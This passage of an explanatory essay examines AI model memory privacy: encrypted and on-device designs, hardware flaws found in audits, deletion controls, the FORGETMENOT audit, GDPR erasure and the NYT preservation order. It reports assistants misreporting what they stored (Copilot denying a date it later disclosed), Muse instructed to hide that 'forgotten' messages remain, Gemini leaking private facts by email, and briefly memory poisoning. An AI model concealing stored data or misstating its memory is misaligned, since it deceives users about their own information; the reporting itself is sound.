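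The method has done less well on persistent memory. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had leaked about 26% of the facts it should have withheld after 48 CIMemories tasks. Training with this method reduced that only to about 21%. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced disclosures in MemJoin but did not eliminate them, and that the model completed fewer of the tasks that depended on content. The new training method in *It Takes Two* kept leaks below 5%, but later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness can make a model worse at keeping memories out of the wrong context, so a provider would have to test again after each update.

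Still, the trade-off between privacy and usefulness doesn't seem fixed. GPT-5 included almost as many needed facts as Qwen-3 32B while leaking just over a third as many unneeded ones. Mistral 7B, the weakest model in the table on most counts, did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Stricter instructions make a given model more private but less useful, while a model with better judgement can improve on both.

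Stricter limits also don't have to depend entirely on the model's judgement. Ordinary software can delete an expired note or keep the memories from one case out of another. Deciding where to put the boundaries is harder. For instance, a rule that keeps health memories out of cooking questions would hide a user's gluten allergy when they ask for a recipe. Pulipaka and colleagues recommend selecting memories by the task or the user's goal, which would handle this case if the software recognised the task correctly. ChatGPT and Claude already let users keep separate memories for separate projects, but users have to set up the projects and remember to work inside them.

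## The case for memory the provider cannot read

Deleting memories sooner and checking each use still leave the provider with a readable copy of whatever remains. Supporters of a third view think this copy is the main problem. A provider that can read memories can leak them to a hacker, train models on them, sell them along with the company, or receive a court order to hand them over. Its privacy policy may rule out some of this today, but the company can rewrite the policy, and hackers can ignore it. Supporters of this view therefore want providers to leave memory on the user's device or encrypt it with keys that the provider doesn't have.

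Meta built its business on reading users' data, but in August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for a "fully private mode" for personal agents, in which no service provider can see the user's information, as Fried reports. Meta's Muse launched the following month without such a mode. Meta's policies forbid staff to look inside a user's virtual machine, but David Singleton conceded that the company technically could, according to SiliconANGLE. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse also sends limited data out of the machine to run the model and to report on how the system is working.

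### Why ordinary encryption isn't enough

Large online services already encrypt most of the data they hold, but they can still read it. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, distinguishes between data in transit, at rest and in use. Encryption protects a message on its way to the server and on the server's disks. But while a program processes the message, the text is normally unencrypted in the server's working memory, where anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it.

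With an assistant, this happens with every question, because the model receives the memories and the question together as text. Anyone who wants to hide memories from the provider therefore has to decide where to run the model as well as where to store the memories.

### Keeping everything on the device

The simplest design stores and searches the notes on the user's phone or computer and runs the model there too. The provider never receives the text, so it has nothing to leak or hand over. Anyone using the unlocked device can still read the text, as can malicious software with enough access, and thieves have already taken assistants' memory files from personal computers.

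Storing the notes locally isn't enough if the model runs elsewhere. Claude Code keeps its notes on the user's computer, but the model runs on remote servers, so Claude Code sends the notes it loads at the start of a session to those servers.

A fully local assistant must use a smaller model and search a growing history by itself. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) estimates that a person says or hears about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of conversation a day. An assistant that recorded all of it would pass a million tokens in a little over three months. Some cloud models can process that much at once, but the user would have to upload it.

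Zhang and Ma simulated 50 people over 15 days and gave each one an assistant that knew only what its owner had seen or heard. With an 8-billion-parameter model, switching from one memory system to another raised accuracy by 21 to 22 percentage points, while using a model four times as large added at most 4.4. Searching the memories took less than a tenth of a second, though this was on NVIDIA's Spark, a small AI computer much more powerful than a phone. These results are fairly good news for local memory, since better search software is easier to install than a bigger model, but Zhang and Ma judged current memory systems inadequate overall for long personal histories.

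Local storage also doesn't guarantee that deleted text is gone. Deleting an entry from an app's database often only marks its space as free, so forensic software can sometimes recover the text until it is overwritten. A provider's promise never to collect conversations doesn't protect them from someone who gets hold of the phone.

### Encrypting the stored copy

People who use an assistant on several devices want the same memories on all of them, and they don't want to lose everything with a broken phone. A second design therefore keeps a copy with the provider but leaves the key with the user. It works in four steps:

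1. The user's device creates a key and encrypts each memory before uploading it.
2. The provider stores the encrypted copy and passes it to the user's other devices, which also have the key.
3. When the user asks a question, the device decrypts the memories and picks out the relevant ones.
4. The device sends those memories to the model along with the question.

The provider can't read anything at the second step, but at the fourth it can read whatever the device sends if the model runs on the provider's ordinary servers. Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, described its assistant Lumo similarly when it launched in 2025. Proton can't decrypt saved chats, but its servers have to decrypt each new message so that the model can answer it, and Proton promises not to log the decrypted text.

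This design protects well against a hacker who copies the stored chats, but less well against the provider itself. The provider sees only a few memories at a time, but if it broke its promise and recorded every request, it could collect most of the useful memories within months.

### Running the model in protected hardware

The third design is meant to close that gap. The model runs on the provider's servers, but inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose working memory the processor encrypts and isolates from everything else. The provider owns the computer but shouldn't be able to see the data being processed inside that environment.

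The user's device needs proof, called attestation, that it has reached such a machine and that the machine is running the promised software. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains how this works when, for example, a user asks for a summary of unread messages. The server sends the phone measurements of its software, which work like a fingerprint. The phone compares them with a public record kept by another company, and connects only if they match. It then encrypts the messages with a temporary key that Meta can't obtain, and the model reads them inside the protected machine.

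According to NCC Group (2025), a security firm that Meta hired to review the system, an outside company, Fastly, passes requests between users and Meta, which helps to hide who sent them. Another outside company, Cloudflare, keeps the record of approved software, so Meta would find it hard to swap in different software without anyone noticing.

Since 2024, Apple has run a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Apple says its servers delete the user's data after replying, and it publishes the software so researchers can inspect it.

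Neither system is meant to keep the text it processes, so persistent memory needs something more. Confer, an assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, combines protected hardware with passkeys, which are login keys held on the user's devices (*Signal's Privacy Technology Heads to Meta AI, Raising Both Hope and Questions*, 2026). All of Confer's software is open source, and users can check that the servers are running it (Goodin, 2026, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*).

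| Design | Who can read a memory, and when | What the provider could hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The provider, at any time | The whole memory store |
| Local storage and local model | Anyone with access to the unlocked device | Nothing |
| Encrypted storage, ordinary servers | The user's devices; the provider while the model answers | Encrypted copies, plus anything it records while answering |
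| Encrypted storage, protected hardware | The user's devices; software inside the protected machine while the model answers | Encrypted copies, unless the protection has a flaw |

### Trusting the hardware instead

With protected hardware, users rely less on the provider and more on the maker of the processor. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, uses the term "trusted computing base" for all the parts in which a single bug might undermine the whole system. On an ordinary cloud server, these parts include the hardware, the operating system and the software that runs the virtual machines.

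Protected hardware removes much of this list, but not all of it. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, customers of its encrypted service don't have to trust Cohere, the cloud company or the network, but they do have to trust some closed-source software from the hardware maker and the cloud platform. Attestation proves that this software is genuine and identifies its version, but outsiders can't examine it for mistakes.

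Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Meta's system. An attacker who controlled the server could have given the protected machine false information about its hardware and then taken messages or keys from its memory, and the phone's check would still have passed. Meta changed how the machine starts up, so this kind of tampering now alters the measurements and the phone gets a warning. The auditors also found a mistake in how the system checked whether the processor had its latest security updates.

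The flaw defeated the check that users are supposed to rely on, so a successful attestation is good evidence of privacy but not proof. In the design's defense, auditors found the flaw and Meta fixed it. An attacker also needed control of the server, and someone with that much control of an ordinary server could have read the messages anyway.

### The encryption Meta promised for Muse

Meta (2026) announced in September that it would introduce Muse Confidential VM "later this year". The service would encrypt each user's entire virtual machine, including conversations and stored data, with a key that only the user holds. Each virtual machine would run in protected hardware. Meta plans to let selected security firms audit the source code, and to publish the finished software with a log that users can use to check their connection.

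The encryption doesn't seem to have launched. TIME reported on 6 October that it wasn't yet available, and there appear to be no reports of a launch between then and early December. Muse users depend on Meta's policy until it launches, and it will be optional after that.

Muse is also harder to protect than a tool that summarises a few messages. It keeps working after the user closes the app and is instructed to update its files every hour. Its memories therefore have to be readable inside the machine while the user is asleep, which gives anyone who finds a hardware flaw much longer to use it. And if Muse has read the user's email, encrypting Muse's copy does not protect the copy on the email company's servers.

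Users might also doubt that the option will last. In March 2026, when Marlinspike announced that he was bringing Confer's technology to Meta AI, Meta was preparing to remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages in May. Fried adds that some of Muse's privacy protections don't apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram.

### What the model can still give away

Encryption stops people from reading the memory store directly, but they can still get memories through the assistant, which has to read the text to use it. Suppose the woman with epilepsy has an assistant whose memories only her phone can decrypt. When she asks for a message to her manager, the phone decrypts the note about her new dose, and the model might mention the dose in the draft. Prompt injection can also expose memories, wherever the model runs.

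Zhang and Ma tested whether local assistants can keep a secret from someone who shouldn't know it. In their example, Bob asks Charlie's assistant what Alice said about her medical appointment, and the assistant should refuse. When the researchers gave the models exactly the right past conversations, they leaked heavily. The models leaked less with ordinary memory systems, but only because the search had failed to find the secret. A local assistant could therefore leak more as its search improves, unless it also gets better at judging what to share.

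Supporters can accept all this and still want encryption, because it addresses a different danger and doesn't interfere with other safeguards. Muse already has a separate program, Sentinel, on the user's virtual machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Such a program could run inside protected hardware without anyone at Meta reading the memories.

### What users and providers lose

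The most obvious drawback for users is that if they lose the only key to their encrypted memories, the provider can't restore them the way it could reset an ordinary password. Users can avoid this by keeping the key on a second device or writing down a recovery code, although each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal it.

Abuse becomes harder to detect. The essay *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, about a private chat mode that Meta built on protected hardware, acknowledges that employees can no longer easily review flagged conversations. It argues that Meta still made the right choice, and that protected hardware is the most credible way to combine the best models with reasonable data safety. Muse already uses separate models to inspect requests and responses, and a provider could fill part of the gap by running such checks inside the protected machine. But its staff couldn't read a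 flagged conversation to see whether the check was right. Users could choose to send in a conversation, which helps when the user is the victim but not when the user is planning harm.

Memory poisoning would also be harder to clean up if the provider couldn't read users' memories. A provider that discovers a planted sentence in one user's memory can normally search everyone else's for it. Without that access, it has to send out an update that has each user's own software do the search.

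Providers also lose some income and ways to improve their products. They can't train models on conversations they can't read, and by the essay's own account, personalised advertising becomes harder. Meta may be able to afford this with Muse, because Zuckerberg expects to earn small fees on the purchases it handles. Background features such as ChatGPT's dreaming could continue, but would have to run on the user's device or in protected hardware. An employer that needs to search its staff's memories, as Microsoft 365 Copilot allows, would need its own key.

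People who appear in someone else's memory store might be slightly worse off in one way. If a woman asked Meta what her friend's Muse had recorded about her, Meta could truthfully say it had no way to look. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, objects on similar grounds to Meta's devices with cameras and microphones. He told Fried that confidential processing doesn't solve the problem of putting surveillance systems out into the world. Confidential processing would still keep what the friend's Muse recorded from Meta's staff and from anyone who broke into its servers, protection the woman can't count on now.

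## Can users see and delete what is stored?

ChatGPT has no single control, other than deleting the whole account, that removes a fact about the user everywhere it is stored. The fact may be in a chat, a saved memory, the memory summary, a file or a connected app, and OpenAI tells users to check all of them to remove it.

### What each control removes

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is filing for bankruptcy and uploads a letter from his lawyer. ChatGPT saves a note about the bankruptcy and mentions it a week later in another chat, while helping him plan a budget. He has also connected his Gmail account, which contains emails from the lawyer. When the case is over, he wants ChatGPT to forget the bankruptcy. The table shows how much each control helps, based on OpenAI's memory page, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

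| What he does | What it changes | Where the bankruptcy remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT should bring it up less often | Everywhere |
| Deletes the saved memory | Removes the note, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Both chats, the letter, the emails |
| Deletes the first chat | Removes the chat from view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | The note, the budget chat, the emails, and the letter if ChatGPT saved it separately |
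| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Removes what ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The note, both chats, the letter, the emails |
| Turns memory off | Stops ordinary personalization from memory | Both chats, the letter, the emails |
| Disconnects Gmail | Stops ChatGPT from reading the mailbox in future | The note, the letter, any chat that used the emails, and the emails themselves |

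He will probably miss the budget chat, because he never typed anything about the bankruptcy in it. If he turns memory off, doesn't delete that chat and turns memory back on a year later, ChatGPT may learn about the bankruptcy from it. Archiving the chat wouldn't help, since OpenAI keeps archived chats as long as ordinary ones.

Deleting a chat also removes any synced data from connected apps that ChatGPT kept in that chat, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. OpenAI can keep a deleted chat beyond the 30-day limit for security or legal reasons, and the limit doesn't apply if the company has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. OpenAI's *How to delete your account* describes a similar limit and a similar exception for deleted accounts.

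Separate controls let someone clear out old chats without making ChatGPT forget her gluten allergy. But they also leave the user to work out where a fact is stored, and the labels don't help much. A person who selects "Don't mention this again" could easily think that ChatGPT has deleted something.

### Asking Muse to forget

Muse users can tell the agent to forget something, but the original message may stay in the chat. TIME found an instruction that tells Muse not to point this out or "frame that as something Muse failed to erase". Deleting a memory in ChatGPT may also leave the original message in the chat, but OpenAI tells users this on its help page.

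Meta replied that users can tell Muse to forget things "it's learned". This covers the notes Muse has written, but the reply doesn't explain why Muse should not mention the message.

Muse may also have shared lessons from a user's data before the user tells it to forget something. Muse has instructions to share general lessons with Meta, such as when its nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't share them directly between users' machines. It is unclear whether "forget" also deletes lessons that Muse has already shared.

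### An audit of five assistants

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what the controls described in help pages actually do. In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app made by Luka. They had planned to include Meta AI and Perplexity, but both dropped long-term memory during the study.

The researchers invented two people and gave each about 83 facts in 11 categories, from favourite food to criminal record. They used canaries, which are invented values so unusual that their reappearance shows the assistant has stored them. For example, they chose a young adult with a rare chronic illness over someone with a more typical medical history.

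A language model then wrote conversations in which these people revealed the facts while asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as a lease or a job application. In one version, the user never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other, the user pasted a personal email or document containing wording that an assistant might take as a request to save its contents. The researchers call this "stealth memory injection", although the user pasted the text herself and it contained only her own information.

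They questioned the assistants in three settings:

1. All memory was available.
2. The researchers had deleted the chats but kept saved memory.
3. They had deleted both and waited 48 hours.

In each setting, the researchers asked what the assistant remembered, then asked about each fact separately. They also made indirect requests, such as asking for help with a task that required the fact. They repeated everything three times and collected about 3,800 sessions. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer revealed the fact, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 99% of a sample of 500 answers.

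The table gives results for the version in which nobody asked the assistant to remember anything. The first two columns of figures count facts, and the last three give the share of answers that disclosed the fact in question.

| Assistant | Facts stored | Facts on the memory screen | Direct questions, saved memory kept | Direct questions, everything deleted | Indirect requests, everything deleted |
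|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 26% | 13.4% | 12.1% |

The "stored" figures are higher than the shares of answers because a fact counted as stored if it appeared on the memory screen or came up even once when the researchers asked the assistant directly.

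### What users could see

On average, the assistants had stored 49% of the facts, but their memory screens showed only 21%. Jarin and colleagues report a smaller gap, about 20 percentage points, because they compare the screen only with answers to questions about individual facts.

ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 facts and showed users 33 of them. It stored 91% of the facts about health and all of those about money. Copilot's and Gemini's screens showed none of the facts, though both assistants could answer questions about roughly a third of them. Google was offering a memory summary in Gemini by October, so Gemini users may see more now.

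Claude came closest to showing everything it had stored, listing 21 of 26 facts. Anthropic describes Claude's list as complete, but it published that description in August, after the audit, so the five missing facts don't necessarily contradict it.

OpenAI also suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers. When asked this in the audit, ChatGPT named only 26 facts, fewer than the screen showed. The question worked better for Replika, which named 35, and it revealed more than the empty screens did for Gemini and Copilot. Claude named only five. Even specific questions can get false answers. When the researchers asked Copilot whether it remembered the user's date of birth, it said it didn't have it, but then gave the date in response to an indirect request.

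The assistants usually stored a larger share of facts from pasted text than from ordinary conversation. Copilot's share rose from 40% to 65% and Claude's from 31% to 47%, while the share for ChatGPT, which already stored most of the facts, rose only to 84%. Replika's share fell from 59% to about 47%. Claude stored no identifiers from ordinary conversation but stored half of those in pasted text, including phone numbers and email addresses.

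Claude acknowledged saving a fact from a pasted document in only 21% of attempts, compared with 82% for Gemini, so a user who relied on Claude's replies could well have underestimated how much it had stored. The acknowledgement rate isn't directly comparable with the storage figure, because the rate is based on every attempt, while the storage figure includes any fact that appeared even once.

### What came back after deletion

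After the researchers deleted everything, Claude and Gemini disclosed almost nothing from ordinary conversation. ChatGPT still disclosed a deleted fact in 26.7% of answers to direct questions, down from 35.0%. It brought up the user's ulcerative colitis, drug use, estrangement from their parents and approval for an H-1B work visa. Replika disclosed mental health facts in about 69% of answers.

After the pasted text, every assistant disclosed something. When asked directly, ChatGPT disclosed the fact in 28.3% of its answers, Replika in 17.8%, Gemini in 7.9%, Claude in 5.0% and Copilot in 1.9%. Gemini's figure reflects deletion of the activity history only, because the option to delete all memories described in Google's instructions wasn't available in the researchers' accounts.

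Deletion barely changed Copilot's disclosure of facts from ordinary conversation (24.8% before, 23.8% after), but for pasted text it cut disclosure from 33.3% to 1.9%. Copilot may have stored the two kinds of information in different places. Its memory screen was empty after ordinary conversation, so the researchers had no entries to delete there. After pasted text, the screen showed 39.8% of the facts, and deleting those entries may have worked. If this explanation is right, users can't delete the information that the screen doesn't show. But one failed deletion in one account could produce a similar pattern.

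### How far to trust the results

The study has no control account that had never received the facts, so it is hard to know how often an assistant would guess the right answer. Many of the facts, such as a person's gender or language, have only a few likely values, so those values can't all be rare. Jarin and colleagues checked how unusual their values were with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which may assign different probabilities than the models in the audit.

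Guessing probably explains only a small part of the results, though. ChatGPT is unlikely to have guessed ulcerative colitis or an H-1B visa. Copilot also provides a rough control, because it was asked about the same invented people in both versions. If it could guess the facts, it should have done so after the pasted text too, but there it was right only 1.9% of the time.

In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a laboratory test of memory systems, a single question recovered a deleted fact from about two thirds of the test profiles for one kind of memory. The same test recovered the fact from none of the 200 control profiles, which had never contained it, so luck can't explain the difference.

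The audit's own questions may also have created memories. The researchers describe the three settings as removing information progressively, so they apparently questioned each account at length before deleting anything. If ChatGPT answered one of those questions by quoting a fact from an old chat, then saved that fact as a new memory, the memory would remain after the researchers deleted the chats. They would then count it as stored from the original conversation, which could inflate the figures for storage.

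This explanation is less likely for the disclosures after full deletion, because the researchers also deleted the earlier questions and answers. But an assistant that guessed a fact correctly in the first round could have saved its answer and repeated it in the next two rounds. The appendix describes how the researchers deleted memories and chose unusual values, but it doesn't rule out either problem.

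The 48-hour wait limits what the study can show about permanent deletion. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to remove a chat from its systems, and warns that changes to memory can take time to spread. The researchers deleted all of ChatGPT's chats and saved memories, but the steps they list don't include turning off "Reference chat history", which schedules information remembered from past chats for deletion. ChatGPT may therefore have answered from information that was due to be deleted within weeks, in which case OpenAI may have kept to its 30-day limit. But a user who hands a laptop to a colleague two days after deleting everything could still expose that information.

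Refusals might make deletion look more effective than it was, because an assistant can decline to reveal a fact it still stores. Gemini cited privacy or safety policy more often than any other assistant in the audit, so its 0% is better evidence that it wouldn't disclose the information when asked directly than that Google had deleted it.

Two invented people are also a very small sample. If deletion failed in one account for some unusual reason, that would affect half the results for that assistant and version. Free accounts may behave differently from paid ones. OpenAI was only beginning to introduce its newest memory system in June, so the ChatGPT results may describe the older design. Jarin and colleagues call for more personas and tests of paid versions.

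Even so, the gap between what assistants stored and what they showed seems too large for guessing or stray memories to explain fully. The evidence on deletion is good for the first two days, but there is little evidence about what happens after a month. A second round of questions 31 days after deletion, with a control account, would settle much of the doubt. None of the five companies appears to have responded publicly to the study, which came out on 24 November.

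### Memories in an outgoing email

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether stored facts could reach someone else. They used only Gemini, because the other assistants didn't send emails on their own during the study. Gemini had access to everything in the account's memory, including facts from pasted text. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared in the received email but not in the conversation that produced it, which left memory as the only likely source.

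Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 facts (71%) in at least one email, and it leaked the fact being tested in 31.9% of attempts. The emails included a home address, a mother's maiden name, heavy drinking with blackouts, and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Gemini leaked identifiers less often, at a rate of about 10%.

The researchers made these requests from inside the account and designed them to bring out memories, so the result doesn't show how often Gemini would reveal something in an ordinary email, or whether an outsider could make it do so. But it does show that Gemini could send very private facts to another person without reliably checking whether they belonged in the message. Deleting such a memory from Gemini afterwards wouldn't remove it from the recipient's inbox.

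### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives the people it protects a right to have an organisation erase personal data about them in certain circumstances, whether or not its app lets them delete the data themselves. The right applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, has processed it unlawfully, or has no other legal basis for keeping it after the person withdraws consent. The organisation normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complicated requests.

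The right covers personal data in general, including an assistant's inferences about someone. If the man with the bankruptcy lived in Lyon, he could ask OpenAI to erase everything it held about the bankruptcy without working out which of its systems contained it. However, a company may not be technically able to find and remove everything it has derived from a memory.

California's right is narrower in that it covers only personal information that a business has collected from the consumer, so it might not cover an inference the assistant made itself.

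Article 17 lets an organisation refuse to erase data to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression, for certain public health or research purposes, or to bring or defend a legal claim. It can also refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data. It is less clear whether OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats fits the law. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, but removing a name and an account number doesn't always make a chat anonymous. A long chat about a bankruptcy could still identify the person through their job, town and the dates.

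The incomplete memory screens also make the right to erasure harder to use, since people are unlikely to ask a company to delete data they don't know it has. They can ask for a copy of their data first, as participants in Dash and colleagues' study did. But that study analysed saved memories, so it doesn't show whether the copy includes everything ChatGPT can draw from past chats.

Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply existing access and deletion rights to assistants' memory and to require functional deletion. Deletion is functional if nobody can recover the information from the assistant afterwards and it no longer affects the assistant's behaviour. Outsiders can test for this by asking the assistant questions, whereas only the company can check what is on its disks. But an assistant could pass the test while the company kept a copy the assistant couldn't reach. In 2025, a court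 required OpenAI to keep copies of that kind.

### The New York Times preservation order

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

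When a user deleted a chat, it disappeared from their account as usual, but the order required OpenAI to keep a copy in a separate system. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), this applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own products. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, as were developers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing.

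MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy promises. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned some users might want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may have, but the order also covered people who had deleted conversations about their health or marriage.

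OpenAI's general duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that the court recorded in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also has to preserve new outputs from certain accounts that the two sides agreed on, MLex reports.

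If a person in New York and a person in Paris each deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI therefore still has to keep the New Yorker's chat but not the Parisian's. When OpenAI answered users' questions that June, it said it was complying with the American court order because it had to follow the law, but it didn't settle whether the order broke the GDPR. Article 17's exception for legal duties covers duties under EU law or the law of a member state, so an American court order wouldn't automatically qualify, though OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims.

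In its latest public update, from 22 October 2025, OpenAI said it still held limited user data from April to September 2025. The period probably starts in April because, when the order came, OpenAI hadn't yet erased chats that users had deleted in the previous 30 days. Only a small legal and security team can access the data, and OpenAI can use it only to meet legal obligations. At the time of the update, the company wasn't handing it over to the newspaper or the court.

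In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the two sides were still waiting for a ruling that could decide central parts of the case without a trial. OpenAI hasn't announced that it has erased the 2025 chats, so it probably still has them, more than a year after the users deleted them.

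## Can everything derived from a memory be removed?

Even if OpenAI erased every chat it kept for the New York Times case, it might still hold text its systems wrote from them. An assistant with memory keeps writing new text based on old text, and deleting the original leaves the new text unchanged unless the software looks for that text too.

### Where a deleted remark survives

Suppose the woman with epilepsy tells her assistant about her diagnosis, then deletes the message a month later. By then the assistant may have repeated the diagnosis in its replies, put it in a summary, or inferred from it that she doesn't drive. The search index may hold an embedding of the message. If she left the training option on, the provider may have trained a model on the chat.

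Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how often such copying happens. They planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in long test conversations, and had a 7-billion-parameter model write summaries and facts as the conversations went on. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly into at least one summary or fact. They also found that when a memory is deleted from mem0, an open-source memory tool, mem0 writes the old text into its history table.

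A search index often marks a deleted embedding as deleted without erasing it, as an app's database on a phone does. The index does this because erasing the embedding would slow down searches. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested what someone with access to the files, for example through a stolen backup, could learn from these leftover embeddings. They recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from 98 deleted entries about living people on Wikipedia, but almost nothing readable from intensive-care notes full of medical shorthand. Encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key reduced recovery to zero.

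### One remark as a graph

The table follows the diagnosis through an invented memory store. The middle column lists the items that were in the assistant's context when it wrote each new item.

| Item | Made from | If she deletes item 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Her message about the diagnosis | – | Must go |
| 2. Her message about a triathlon in June | – | Stays |
| 3. Saved note: "has epilepsy" | 1 | Must go |
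| 4. Summary of the week | 1 and 2 | Must go, but the assistant can rewrite it from 2 |
| 5. Profile line: "shouldn't swim alone" | 4 | Must go |
| 6. Training plan with supervised swims | 2 and 5 | Must go, but the assistant can rewrite it from 2 |
| 7. Email from her pharmacy about a prescription | – | Stays |

Drawn as arrows, the links are:

> 1 → 3
>
> 1 → 4 → 5 → 6
>
> 2 → 4 and 2 → 6

The software finds what to remove by starting at item 1 and following the arrows. A search for the word "epilepsy" would miss items 5 and 6, which depend on the diagnosis without naming it. Removing them could be dangerous, though, because a plan rewritten from item 2 alone might include swimming alone. The pharmacy's email also stays, so the assistant might work out the diagnosis again from the drug's name.

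### The strict standard

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, argue that after a deletion, an agent should behave like a twin that never saw the information. A guessing game makes this precise. A coin toss decides whether an observer gets a system that held an item and deleted it, or one that never held it. The observer examines the system and guesses which it is. The deletion meets the standard if

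|2 · Pr[*b*′ = *b*] − 1| ≤ *ε*

Here *b* is the result of the coin toss, *b*′ is the observer's guess, and Pr[*b*′ = *b*] is the probability that the guess is right. The left side is the observer's advantage, which is 0 for an observer who is right half the time, 0.2 for one who is right 60% of the time, and 1 for one who is never wrong. The number *ε* (epsilon) is the largest advantage the standard allows and should be close to zero.

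The result depends on what the observer can examine. A system might pass when the observer can only chat with it and fail when the observer also has its files and backups. Ameur and colleagues give the observer every file ever written and the current keys. Their game is slightly different, because the observer has to say which of two texts the system stored and deleted. Their system hides the deleted text but leaves the list of items and links readable, so an observer could still see that something had been there.

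Meeting the standard also doesn't make the fact impossible to discover. If the pharmacy's email would reveal the epilepsy to an assistant that had never seen item 1, the email may also reveal it after item 1 has been perfectly deleted.

### What "deleted" can mean

A provider could tell the woman that her diagnosis is gone after doing quite different things.

| Claim | What it means | What can remain |
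|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The assistant has an instruction not to mention the diagnosis, or its searches skip it | Everything |
| Record deletion | The software removes item 1 | Items 3 to 6, the index and backups |
| Functional deletion | Nobody can get the diagnosis from the assistant, and it no longer affects what the assistant does | Copies the assistant can't reach |
| Rebuilding | The software discards everything made from item 1 and makes it again from the other sources | The pharmacy's email, trained weights and copies outside the system |

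Some memory systems are designed to hide outdated information rather than erase it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps every old version of a memory but leaves outdated versions out of ordinary searches. The old versions are useful for checking how a profile changed.

Yao and colleagues compared several of these approaches on agents that had already used a piece of information in answers, summaries or plans. Deleting the memory record made no difference, and agents still revealed the information in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Telling agents to forget the information worked better when the researchers asked about an ordinary task. But when they tried six kinds of question on each agent, at least one always got the agent to reveal it.

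Information can also influence an agent's choices without the agent mentioning it. In another test, the agent chose between two similar companies after the user had withdrawn a preference against one of them. An agent that had never heard the preference avoided that company 32% of the time. When the researchers removed the original message but kept the agent's own notes, the agent avoided the company 80% of the time without ever giving the reason. After rebuilding, the figure was 32%.

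Rebuilding doesn't have to start from the beginning. If a session has *T* steps and the unwanted information enters at step *τ* (tau), everything before *τ* is already clean, and the software has to redo

*T* − *τ* + 1

steps. If the information enters at step 90 of 100, that means 11 steps. However, the method replays the user's later messages as they were, although she might have written something else if the earlier exchange had never happened.

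### Tracking what each memory was made from

To rebuild the right items, the software needs a record of where each one came from. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes DeLLM, a system that keeps such a record for every reply. It gives the model at most the five most relevant past messages and records which ones it used. When the user deletes a message *m*, DeLLM removes the set Dep(*m*), which contains *m*, every reply the model wrote with *m* in view, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in view, and so on.

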